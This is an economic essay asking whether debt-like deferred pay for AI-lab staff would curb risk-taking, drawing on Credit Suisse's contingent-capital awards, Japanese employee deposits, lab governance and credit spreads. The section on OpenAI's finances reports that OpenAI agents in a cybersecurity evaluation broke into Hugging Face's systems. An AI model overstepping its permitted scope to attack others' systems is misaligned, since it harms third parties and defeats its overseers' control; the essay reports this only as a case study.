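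On 19 March 2023, with Credit Suisse close to collapse, UBS agreed to buy it. The Swiss state supported the deal with a guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses and a liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion. The same day, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write down its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16 billion francs, to zero. FINMA (2023) explained that the bonds' terms required this in a "Viability Event", which included extraordinary government support.

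Credit Suisse argued that the order did not cover the staff awards because other companies in the group had granted them. FINMA rejected this argument on 22 March, and staff lost all 360 million francs. The bank then asked a court for temporary protection from the ruling but withdrew its request on 9 May and decided not to appeal, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *No appeal filed by Credit Suisse Group AG* (2023).

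The rescue treated different kinds of claim so unevenly that the choice of design would have made a large difference:

| Kind of pay | What its holders would have faced |
| --- | --- |
| Contingent capital award | Total loss |
| Squam Lake holdback | Almost certainly total loss, because the state guaranteed emergency loans |
| Tung's subordinated bonds | A lower market price beforehand, but no write-down |
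| Bolton and colleagues' swap-linked pay | Cuts before the rescue, as the bank's spread rose |
| Dudley's performance bond | Cuts after any large fine, with the rest available to recapitalise the bank |
| Shares | A steep loss, but some payment from UBS |

Surprisingly, FINMA left the bank's subordinated tier 2 bonds untouched, and these are the closest match to what Tung had in mind. Bankers paid in these bonds would have kept a claim that UBS later honoured. Shareholders, who normally rank last, also received something, while staff with contingent capital awards got nothing.

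### The court cases

About 50 Credit Suisse bankers had sued FINMA over the awards by the end of May 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse bankers sue after bond based-bonuses rendered worthless* (2023). About 2,500 bondholders had also contested the bond write-down, in roughly 230 appeals to the Federal Administrative Court.

In October 2025 that court ruled in a lead case that FINMA's write-down order had no sufficient basis in Swiss law. *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, a Mondaq article by the lawyer Khosa (2026), notes that the court did not restore the bonds or award compensation. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling while it considers the case. The article reported in March 2026 that the appeal was still pending. FINMA had treated the staff awards as part of the same order, so a final ruling against FINMA could also help the employees.

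Courts have dismissed claims against the Swiss state. In July 2026, a US appeals court dismissed a suit by investors seeking about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and has immunity in American courts, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*. Feller and Frey (2026) report in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* that the Supreme Court upheld the government's use of emergency powers in the rescue.

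A separate dispute concerned ordinary bonuses, which had no crisis trigger. The Swiss finance department cancelled all unpaid bonuses for Credit Suisse's top managers and cut those of the next two levels by 50 and 25 percent. A lower court ruled for the roughly 1,000 affected bankers in 2025, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in October 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Bukták a prémiumot a bankárok, de a UBS bank fellélegezhet* (2026). The judges found that paying large bonuses after a publicly funded rescue would be against the public interest, even though UBS no longer needed the state's support. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) confirms that the cuts were lawful for all three levels.

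Those managers lost money, but they could hardly have factored in such a cut when they made their decisions years earlier. The Squam Lake economists had wanted clear triggers partly so that governments would not have to improvise like this. The AT1 case shows that even a trigger written into the contract may leave the outcome uncertain, since three years after the rescue the bondholders still did not know whether their loss was lawful.

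### Why the awards may have changed so little

By March 2021 Credit Suisse had been granting the awards for seven years. That month it lost about $5.5 billion when one of its clients, the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, collapsed, and it froze about $10 billion of funds linked to the failed lender Greensill. The awards did not make its bankers careful enough to avoid these failures, but we can't tell whether they had some effect, because nobody can observe how the bank would have behaved without them.

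The awards were small compared with what economists had proposed. For a banker with a salary of 250,000 francs and a bonus of the same size, awards worth 10 to 15 percent of the bonus, held for three years, would build up to between 75,000 and 112,500 francs. The Squam Lake holdback, at 20 percent of total pay for five years, would reach 500,000 francs.

Credit Suisse staff already stood to lose more through their shares than through their contingent capital awards. The fall in the share price cut the value of their deferred stock by over $600 million, according to American Banker's *Credit Suisse staff face more deferred pay pain on Swiss ban*, compared with about $390 million for the contingent capital awards. A month before the rescue, the bank had also granted 210 million francs of special share awards that would pay out only if the share price reached 3.82 francs at the end of 2025.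 Like a newly granted option, such an award rewards gambling, so it creates the opposite incentive to contingent capital.

With so many holders, each had little reason to think about the bank's survival. A trade that raised the chance of a rescue by 0.01 percentage points would cost the holders an average of 36,000 francs in total. The trader would lose about 7 francs of that and might add thousands to their next bonus. A chief executive has more influence over whether a bank survives, but most of the awards went to people well below that level.

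The studies of bank chiefs' pensions can't fill this gap because their pay data come from 2006 (Van Bekkum) and 2007 (Bolton and colleagues), before UBS or Credit Suisse granted any contingent capital awards. Credit Suisse's rules might allow a better test. If awards went only to directors and above, a researcher with access to the bank's records could see whether directors became more cautious after 2014 than employees one rank below. Promotion also changes a person's duties, so the researcher would need to measure how the difference between the two groups changed in 2014.

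UBS paid its senior staff in much the same way as Credit Suisse, but with a longer wait and a higher capital threshold for its top executives, and it was healthy enough to buy Credit Suisse in 2023. The stricter terms may have helped, but the two banks also had different businesses and managers, and had drawn different lessons from UBS's government rescue in 2008. A bonus worth a few months' salary is unlikely to explain much of why UBS fared better.

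## Whether the effect reaches ordinary employees, and whether employees can move a lab

Most of the people studied so far ran their companies. A lab would offer deferred pay mainly to engineers and researchers, who may think less about whether their employer can pay its debts and have much less say in what it does.

### Savings deposited with a Japanese employer

Japanese companies have long let their staff deposit savings with them, much as customers do with a bank. The company owes employees this money until they withdraw it, so the deposits are inside debt held by ordinary workers. Unlike deferred pay, which workers haven't yet received, the deposits come from savings they already have.

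*Employee Inside Debt and Firm Risk-Taking* (Dasgupta, Lin and colleagues, 2014) studied 2,104 Japanese firms. Firms with more employee deposits made fewer risky investments, and their shares moved less with the market and had smaller firm-specific swings. Low borrowing can't explain their lower risk, because they had more debt relative to their size, which normally makes shares more volatile. Some of that extra debt may be the deposits themselves, since a deposit is a debt of the firm.

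The selection problem from the executive studies applies here too, since staff are more willing to leave savings with a safe, long-established company. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore used a change in the law. Before 2003, employee deposits counted as senior debt when a court reorganised a failing company. A new law that year capped the amount that had this protection and treated the rest as junior debt. Suppose the cap covered 1 million yen of a worker's 3 million, and junior creditors recovered 40 percent of what they were owed. The worker could once have expected to get everything back but would now lose 1.2 million. (The figures are invented.)

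Employees responded by withdrawing deposits on a large scale. The withdrawals allow a better test than comparing one firm with another, because their cause had nothing to do with any single firm's plans. If deposits restrain risk-taking, firms that had held large employee deposits should have become riskier afterwards, relative to firms that had held few. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that deposits do restrain risk-taking.

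The test still leaves other explanations open. Firms with large deposit schemes may have been older or more industrial than the rest, and their risk could have changed after 2003 for other reasons. Losing the deposits also meant losing a source of funding, which might have made a firm riskier even if its employees had no influence on its decisions.

It is also unclear how the employees influenced their companies. A conference summary of *Employee Inside Debt and Firm Risk-Taking* (2013) argues that deposits help to monitor risk-taking and reveal risks. This could work most simply through withdrawals, which don't require workers to persuade a manager of anything. Workers who see that a new product is failing can take their savings out, which costs the company money and may alert its other lenders.

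Depositors' response to the new law fits this explanation. The law exposed more of their deposits to loss. Under the theory of inside debt, that should have given them a stronger reason to press for caution, but many withdrew their money instead. Ordinary employees evidently notice where they would rank in a bankruptcy, at least when the law changes and their savings are at stake. This partly answers Alces and Galle's worry that people treat such claims as savings and never think about default.

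But deferred pay at a lab would have to be locked in, so employees couldn't withdraw their money, which was the main thing a worried Japanese depositor could do. The study is therefore better evidence that ordinary staff respond to default risk than that staff who can't withdraw their money will make the firm more careful.

Workers also seem to consider an employer's debts when they choose a job. Firms with more debt tend to employ and recruit more people whose households have varied sources of earnings. When an employer's borrowing changes substantially, some workers change jobs. A lab that paid partly in debt might likewise attract more cautious people, even if the pay changed nobody's mind. But people who are careful with their own money aren't necessarily careful about AI, and those who turned the lab down would probably join a rival that paid in shares.

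German law gives employees more direct influence by reserving for them half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies. These boards appoint and oversee the managers. An employee on such a board can object to a risky plan before the company adopts it, and has a reason to do so even without inside debt, because many colleagues would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. Engineers at an AI lab have no comparable seat, and most could quickly find another job.

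### One engineer among thousands

Suppose a lab with 5,300 staff, as many as Anthropic had in September 2026, owes each of them $140,000 in five years. If the lab went bankrupt and employees recovered 40 percent of what they were owed, each would lose $84,000. Suppose also that delaying an imminent model release for further tests would cut the chance of bankruptcy by 5 percentage points. The delay would then be worth an average of $4,200 in deferred pay to each employee, or about $22 million to the staff as a whole.

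Suppose one engineer considers arguing for the delay. This would take time and might annoy a manager, and it has a 1 percent chance of changing the decision. The engineer gains $42 on average from speaking up, while colleagues gain more than $220,000 between them, whether or not they help. Everyone would benefit if somebody acted, but each person does better by leaving it to the others, which economists call a free-rider problem.

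The table applies the same calculation to people with more influence or larger claims. All the figures are invented.

| Who argues for the delay | Deferred claim | Loss in a bankruptcy | Chance of changing the decision | Average gain from arguing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer on another team | $140,000 | $84,000 | 1% | $42 |
| Tester who has to approve the release | $140,000 | $84,000 | 50% | $2,100 |
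| Leading researcher | $10 million | $6 million | 10% | $30,000 |
| Chief executive | $10 million | $6 million | 90% | $270,000 |

Theories of inside debt mostly describe people like the manager in the last row, who makes the decision alone and has a lot to lose. The engineer is more like the Credit Suisse trader who stood to lose about 7 francs by making a rescue slightly more likely. Even the tester, who has real power over this release, gains little compared with a year's pay at a lab.

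Shares have the same problem, since an engineer who holds them also gets only a small part of the benefit from speaking up. But the problem makes debt-like pay hard to introduce voluntarily. An engineer who agrees to swap $100,000 of shares for the promise gives up $160,000 if the lab triples in value, and one person's swap will hardly change the lab's decisions. Even staff who would like everyone to be paid this way have a reason to wait for others to swap first.

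The calculation assumes that influencing a lab takes effort or risk, and that employees weigh this against the money at stake. But much influence at work takes little of either, such as a comment in a meeting or an answer to a manager's question. Pay might affect what employees say in these moments by making some conclusions more comfortable than others. An engineer whose shares will double after a successful launch may find it easier to believe that the tests were thorough enough. This is plausible, but it depends on psychology that the standard models of inside debt leave out.

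### When staff act together

The free-rider problem shrinks when many people act at once, because each risks less and the group is harder to ignore. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

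OpenAI's staff had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many employees were also loyal to Altman or angry at how little the board had explained, so nobody can say how much the money mattered.

Debt-like pay probably wouldn't have led OpenAI's employees to act differently. Someone who was owed a fixed sum by the company would also have wanted to stop it from falling apart, and bringing Altman back looked like the quickest way to do that. The episode is strong evidence that employees can move a lab. But the board they defeated had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors, so employees won't always use their power to slow a lab down.

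More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signers were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now.

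This hardly counts as staff pushing a lab against its will, because Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. The statement's modest request also reflects a problem that employees can't solve inside one company. A lab that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not pace its development unless the rest of the industry does too. If that is right, a more cautious staff would still face the company's fear of falling behind.

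Disputes inside the labs in the following months are better evidence of employees' influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

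OpenAI gave a different explanation for its change of policy. It said there was a lot of internal debate, but that the pace of its technology's progress drove its positions. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were reacting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and had decided to shape rules that now looked inevitable. Staff pressure could also have mattered, but its effect can't be separated from these other causes on the basis of public accounts.

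On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate, although OpenAI's stated reason was a breach of trust. Whatever the reason, the firings may have made colleagues more careful about what they say in public.

The influence Curi describes belongs mostly to a small group of elite researchers, who have it because they are hard to replace. One OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. Having influence concentrated in a few people helps with the free-rider problem, since each of them has more reason to act than if it were spread across thousands.

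It also makes debt-like pay harder to use where it would matter most. These researchers can already negotiate favourable vesting schedules, so they are the most likely to refuse a five-year wait or accept an offer of shares elsewhere. A lab could impose the new pay on junior engineers much more easily, but they have less say. If employees who resigned lost their deferred pay, leaving would cost them more, which would weaken their threat to leave, the main source of their influence over management.

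### The votes that Anthropic's employees hold

Anthropic has given all employees except its co-founders a formal vote through Class E shares, according to its prospectus. These shares carry no claim on the company's profits or assets, and employees receive them on top of the ordinary shares and options in their pay.

Ordinary shares give employees almost no control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. Holders of ordinary voting shares, including employees, split the remaining 49.9 percent.

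Employees' shares could, however, help decide the result if the co-founders disagree. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the special share. If they can't reach a majority, the special share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The special share also disappears once fewer than three co-founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

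Anthropic describes Class E shares on the cover of its prospectus as voting "only on certain limited matters", and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) likewise describes a vote on a few narrow matters. Mowshowitz concludes more specifically that the co-founders and the employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. That suggests the limited matters include the trust's powers, but it doesn't establish which decisions employees can vote on or how large a majority they would need.

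In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, so a power to overrule it is not entirely new. The co-founders' need for the staff's help to overrule it would be new.

If Mowshowitz is right, employees' pay is unusually likely to make a difference in this vote. Suppose the trust's directors held back a profitable model and the co-founders wanted to override them. An employee with a large shareholding would gain if the launch went well, while one who was owed a fixed sum would gain only a better chance of being paid. Voting takes very little effort, so even a slight change in what employees wanted could affect the outcome, whereas the $42 in the earlier example was too little to make an engineer argue with a manager.

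An employee with a deferred claim might still vote with the co-founders, out of loyalty or because the company needed the revenue. The vote would matter only in a rare conflict over who governs Anthropic, and it would give staff no direct say over model training, the safety-testing budget or ordinary release dates.

### Shareholders who argue for caution

Some of the largest shareholders at AI labs argue publicly for caution, although the case for debt-like pay assumes that people who hold a lot of equity want their lab to take more risk than is good for the public. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, a figure that may include some options. They were worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. He signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did several co-founders with stakes almost as large.

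Their signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. The statement asked for tools that would let governments control the pace of every lab at once, and a signer would lose less from that than from slowing their own company while rivals carry on. Someone holding $20 billion in shares could support it for financial reasons alone, because a disaster at any lab might lower the value of every lab. Anthropic's co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That would leave Amodei with about $4 billion at the listing price, but most of what he stands to gain from Anthropic's growth would go to other people.

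Debt-like pay would also have little effect on people with this much equity unless it were very large. In Wei and Yermack's study, the average chief executive's inside debt was a quarter of their equity. To match that ratio, Anthropic would have to owe Amodei about $5 billion. A long-serving engineer with $10 million in shares would have to be owed $2.5 million, far more than a lab would owe from replacing a quarter of one year's stock grant with deferred cash.

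Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 after four months at the company, warning that AI could kill everyone. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he told Axios that employees had to stay six months before any of their stock vested, so he gave up all his equity by leaving. His resignation post had more than 115 million views, and several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns.

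Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. If his account is complete, his beliefs about the danger outweighed the money. Moving a quarter of his stock into a fixed claim would hardly have mattered to someone who was prepared to lose all of it.

He nonetheless seemed to think that equity could affect how others judged his motives. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

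A single resignation is weak evidence about the average employee. Mills points out that others who left AI companies over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Some may have stayed until the money was theirs, or they may have become worried only later. Researchers with access to a lab's personnel records could check whether resignations and internal safety complaints rise just after vesting dates. If they do, pay is affecting when people speak up, even among those who eventually speak against the company.

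Deferred pay could make such timing worse. If a lab cancelled the five-year promise whenever someone resigned, an employee with Coxon's doubts would have one more reason to wait. If the lab let people keep the promise after they left, it would still owe money to an employee who resigned and publicly accused it of recklessness. A warning that scared off customers or investors might then reduce that employee's chance of being paid.

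## Whether an AI disaster would make a lab default

Deferred pay gives an employee a financial reason to prevent harm only if the harm would reduce the eventual payout. This isn't guaranteed, because a lab can hurt people and still pay its debts, or run out of money without having hurt anyone.

| | Company keeps paying its debts | Company defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to outsiders | OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | PG&E, a Californian utility that filed for bankruptcy in 2019 over wildfire claims |
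| No harm to outsiders | A lab that releases a well-tested model and sells it at a profit | A lab whose investors stop funding it |

An employee with a fixed claim loses money in both cases on the right and in neither case on the left. If the recovery rate is the same either way, the harm costs the employee

(chance of default with the harm − chance of default without it) × (1 − recovery rate) × claim

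The engineer who was promised $140,000 would lose $4,200 on average from a harm that raised the lab's chance of default from 10 to 15 percent, but would lose nothing from a harm that didn't change that chance, even if it badly hurt other people.

Creditors can lose little even when a company defaults because of harm it caused. PG&E faced wildfire claims it estimated at more than $30 billion, but its bondholders lost little because its power lines were still valuable and its customers had no other supplier. An AI lab would probably have less to sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the younger labs' assets are mostly intangible or consist of skilled people, who can leave.

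### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If an incident like this threatened a lab's solvency, some sign of it should have appeared in OpenAI's finances over the following months.

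Revenue kept growing. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September, 77 percent more than a year earlier. Businesses might have been the first customers to worry about a security breach, but sales to them more than doubled.

Reports in late September had put the annual rate at $70 billion, so the lower figure looked like a sudden drop. Two articles explain the gap without any loss of customers. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the higher number to investors who had applied a growth rate of 70 percent to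 an old estimate of $40 billion.

Investors also valued OpenAI more highly after the breach than before it. The company raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it was in early talks about a round at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and in November investors put in $11 billion at $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion and later cut its target to $20 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The article links the weak demand to OpenAI's losses and to general unease about AI spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million. Safety worries may also have contributed, but the article doesn't mention the breach.

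OpenAI's borrowing costs are harder to track because it has borrowed so little in its own name. A $520 million credit line from Bank of America, reported days before the breach, was enough to make the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026).

The nearest substitute is a loan to SoftBank, a Japanese investor that offered its OpenAI shares as security. The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* (2026) reports that in April, SoftBank and its lenders were discussing $10 billion at about 4.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake* reports that in August, weeks after the breach, five lenders including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan agreed to arrange the full amount. The article doesn't give the final interest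 rate, so the lenders may have charged more than SoftBank had hoped, but they were still willing to lend against OpenAI's shares.

The clearest financial effect was delay. Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to list, Business Today reports, and OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. The company also cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed its safety standards. A lab gets no money from a postponed listing or an unreleased model, so a longer series of incidents could eventually weaken its ability to pay.

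The breach was far smaller than the disasters that worry AI researchers, so it is weak evidence of how a lab would cope with one. But a disaster much larger than the breach can also leave creditors without losses. BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers in 2010 and cost the company more than $60 billion, yet BP kept paying its lenders.

### A funding scare without an accident

CoreWeave buys AI chips and rents their computing power to customers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. It had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026, when investors suddenly doubted it could repay. Yields on some of its bonds rose to between 15 and 16 percent, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, and a bond due in 2032 fell to 77 cents on the dollar.

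Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* attributes the sell-off to renewed doubts about AI's profitability and to inflation data that suggested interest rates would stay high. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that investors had also begun to worry about delays in building data centres. The sell-off happened even though no AI system had hurt anyone. CoreWeave did not default, but its bonds came under pressure again in November.

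A lab could face a similar cash shortage. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026). If it burned another $40 billion in 2028 and raised no more money, it would have little left by the end of that year. Deferred pay due in 2031 would depend on profits that OpenAI doesn't yet make, or on investors who could stop funding it for reasons unrelated to safety.

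### How harm would reach the claim

Harm can lead to default by draining a lab's cash, cutting its revenue or frightening off the people who fund it.

Lawsuits are the most direct way a disaster could make a lab default. In 2025, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would leave labs unable to fully compensate victims. He chose that figure because it was roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought it would plausibly bankrupt Anthropic and several smaller labs, though Anthropic might be able to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, and thought companies such as Alphabet or Microsoft were extremely unlikely to be unable to pay.

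Damages would now probably have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to bankrupt either of the two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, unless investors were already leaving. Anthropic has about $96 billion in cash, according to NDTV Profit, so a $20 billion judgment would take about a fifth of it, and about the same share of OpenAI's.

Insurance would absorb little of a very large loss. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. The lack of coverage is bad for potential victims, but it makes deferred pay a stronger deterrent, because if an insurer paid the whole bill, the lab would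 stay solvent and its staff would collect everything they had earned.

Losing customers could damage a lab more than a court judgment would. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell rival models. After a disaster, those companies could remove Anthropic's models and direct customers to the rival models within days.

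A government could also order a lab to switch its models off. Anthropic would lose its revenue but would still have to pay for its cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage". Nearly $70 billion of its commitments falls due within 12 months, or just under $6 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times (2026). A six-month shutdown would therefore use up about $35 billion, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could afford that now, especially after raising another $107 billion through its listing and a private share sale.

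Such a shutdown would be more dangerous later. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 total about $447.5 billion, an average of roughly $120 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Unless sales grow as fast as Anthropic hopes, a shutdown in 2029 could use up its reserves within months.

Deferred pay also has a fixed date, which may come before a court awards damages. Suppose a lab releases a model in 2026, the model causes a disaster in 2030, and a court awards damages in 2034. An engineer who earned deferred pay in 2026, due in five years, would have collected it in 2031, unless the lab had already defaulted because the disaster drove away its customers and investors.

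### What staff would recover after a disaster

Victims who win damages would generally rank beside staff as unsecured creditors. (A victim who has already obtained a lien on the lab's property would rank higher.) The more the lab owes to victims, the smaller the fraction that everyone in the group recovers. Suppose a bankrupt lab has $40 billion left for unsecured creditors and owes them $50 billion before counting any victims:

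| Damages owed to victims | Total owed to unsecured creditors | Recovery rate | What the engineer gets of $140,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50 billion | 80% | $112,000 |
| $50 billion | $100 billion | 40% | $56,000 |
| $350 billion | $400 billion | 10% | $14,000 |

Shareholders get nothing in any of these cases, but the engineer still gains from limiting the damage, as Edmans and Liu's argument for debt implies. This incentive weakens as the damage grows. The first $50 billion of damages costs the engineer $56,000, while the next $300 billion costs $42,000.

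Fines would matter less, because when a court liquidates a US company, penalties that punish rather than compensate usually rank behind ordinary creditors. A fine could push a lab into bankruptcy but would then take little of its staff's deferred pay.

Suppliers' claims could reduce recoveries even if there were no victims. A bankrupt company can usually abandon a long-term contract, which leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for its losses. If Anthropic abandoned cloud contracts worth several hundred billion dollars, its suppliers would have to find other customers for the computing power. After an AI disaster, or in a general slump, they might not find many. The 40 percent recovery rate in the engineer's example could then be much too high.

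Limited liability caps the engineer's loss at $140,000, whether the victims' losses come to $100 billion or $10 trillion.

The prospect of a rescue would weaken the deterrent further. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports a warning from the credit rating agency S&P that OpenAI's collapse would seriously hurt even Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies, or a government worried about the wider economy, might rescue a failing lab. If employees saw a 50 percent chance of a rescue that honoured their claims in full, their expected loss would halve. A contract could prevent this by cancelling the pay in a rescue, as happened with the Credit Suisse awards.

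If AI killed everyone or caused a general collapse of society, the engineer's cash, shares and deferred pay would all be worthless, so exchanging one for another wouldn't change the incentive to prevent it. Trout argues that nobody can insure against extinction, but that measures to prevent smaller catastrophes may also make extinction less likely. Deferred pay could help only in the same indirect way, by making staff more careful about disasters that a lab's creditors would survive but lose money from.

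### What Anthropic owes

Reports disagree about whether Anthropic has any debt. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says Anthropic had none on its own balance sheet at the end of June 2026. *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (The Business Times, 2026) says the prospectus shows $6.2 billion of debt on the same date.

The $6.2 billion is in convertible notes held by Amazon, which can exchange them for shares instead of being repaid in cash. One count probably leaves the notes out because everyone expected Amazon to take the shares, which would explain the disagreement. Leaving them out is reasonable while Anthropic is thriving, but if it failed before the exchange, Amazon would want its cash and would compete with staff for what was left.

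Anthropic can borrow far more through a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks and an option to issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. The credit line is backed by guarantees and pledged assets, which Anthropic can have released once two of the three main rating agencies judge it a safe borrower. Until then, the banks would be repaid before the staff in a default, if they had lent Anthropic any money.

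Much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips happens through deals in which a separate company takes on the debt, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, most of it with Broadcom's backing, and a second will raise $63 billion. Broadcom's backing protects the senior lenders but would not help Anthropic's employees.

The largest figure is Anthropic's total commitments, which Hindustan Times puts at $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion as of November. Nearly all of the money will go to data centres, electricity and computing power. These commitments aren't debts in the usual sense, because the suppliers still have to provide something in return.

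Anthropic has little debt, but if a gamble went wrong and it couldn't pay its suppliers, they would bear part of the loss. Its shareholders can therefore shift more risk onto others than its debts alone suggest.

### What lenders think the risk is

In June, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of S&P and Moody's, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, the category that cautious lenders such as pension funds prefer or have to buy. 许 reports that KBRA had limited information. It saw Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, and it used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model.

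The three main agencies had not published ratings by the time Anthropic listed, but fund managers expect them to choose something in the BB range as well. A low rating would itself raise the risk of default, because the lab would find it harder to refinance in a crisis. The US market for investment-grade corporate bonds is about five times as large as the market for riskier ones.

The prices of Anthropic's debt give another estimate. About $4.4 billion of the first chip deal was junior debt that depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay, and investors bought it at a yield of about 8.5 percent. Junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals has since traded at yields above 10 percent. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 4.6 percent in late July, and their yields later rose too. A spread of 4.5 percentage points over government bonds is therefore a reasonable rough figure.

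If investors cared only about their average return, the spread would exactly cover the losses they expected. A lender who recovers 40 percent after a default loses 60 percent of the loan, so

yearly chance of default ≈ credit spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 4.5% ÷ 0.6 = 7.5%

Over five years this comes to 1 − *e*^(−5 × 0.075), or about 31 percent. The engineer's invented spread of 3 points gives about 22 percent, close to the 21 percent in the original example.

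The same calculation works for the price of insuring a company's debt against default. The insurance prices below come from October and November 2026.

| Borrower | Spread or insurance price | Implied yearly chance of default | Implied chance over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.39% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Oracle | 2.88% | 4.8% | 21% |
| SoftBank | 4.24% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Anthropic (junior chip debt, assumed spread) | 4.50% | 7.5% | 31% |
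| CoreWeave | About 12% | 20% | 63% |

The Standard's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* gives the figures for Oracle and SoftBank, and UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026) gives the figure for Nvidia. Press reports that investors saw a more than 60 percent chance of CoreWeave failing to pay were probably based on this arithmetic too.

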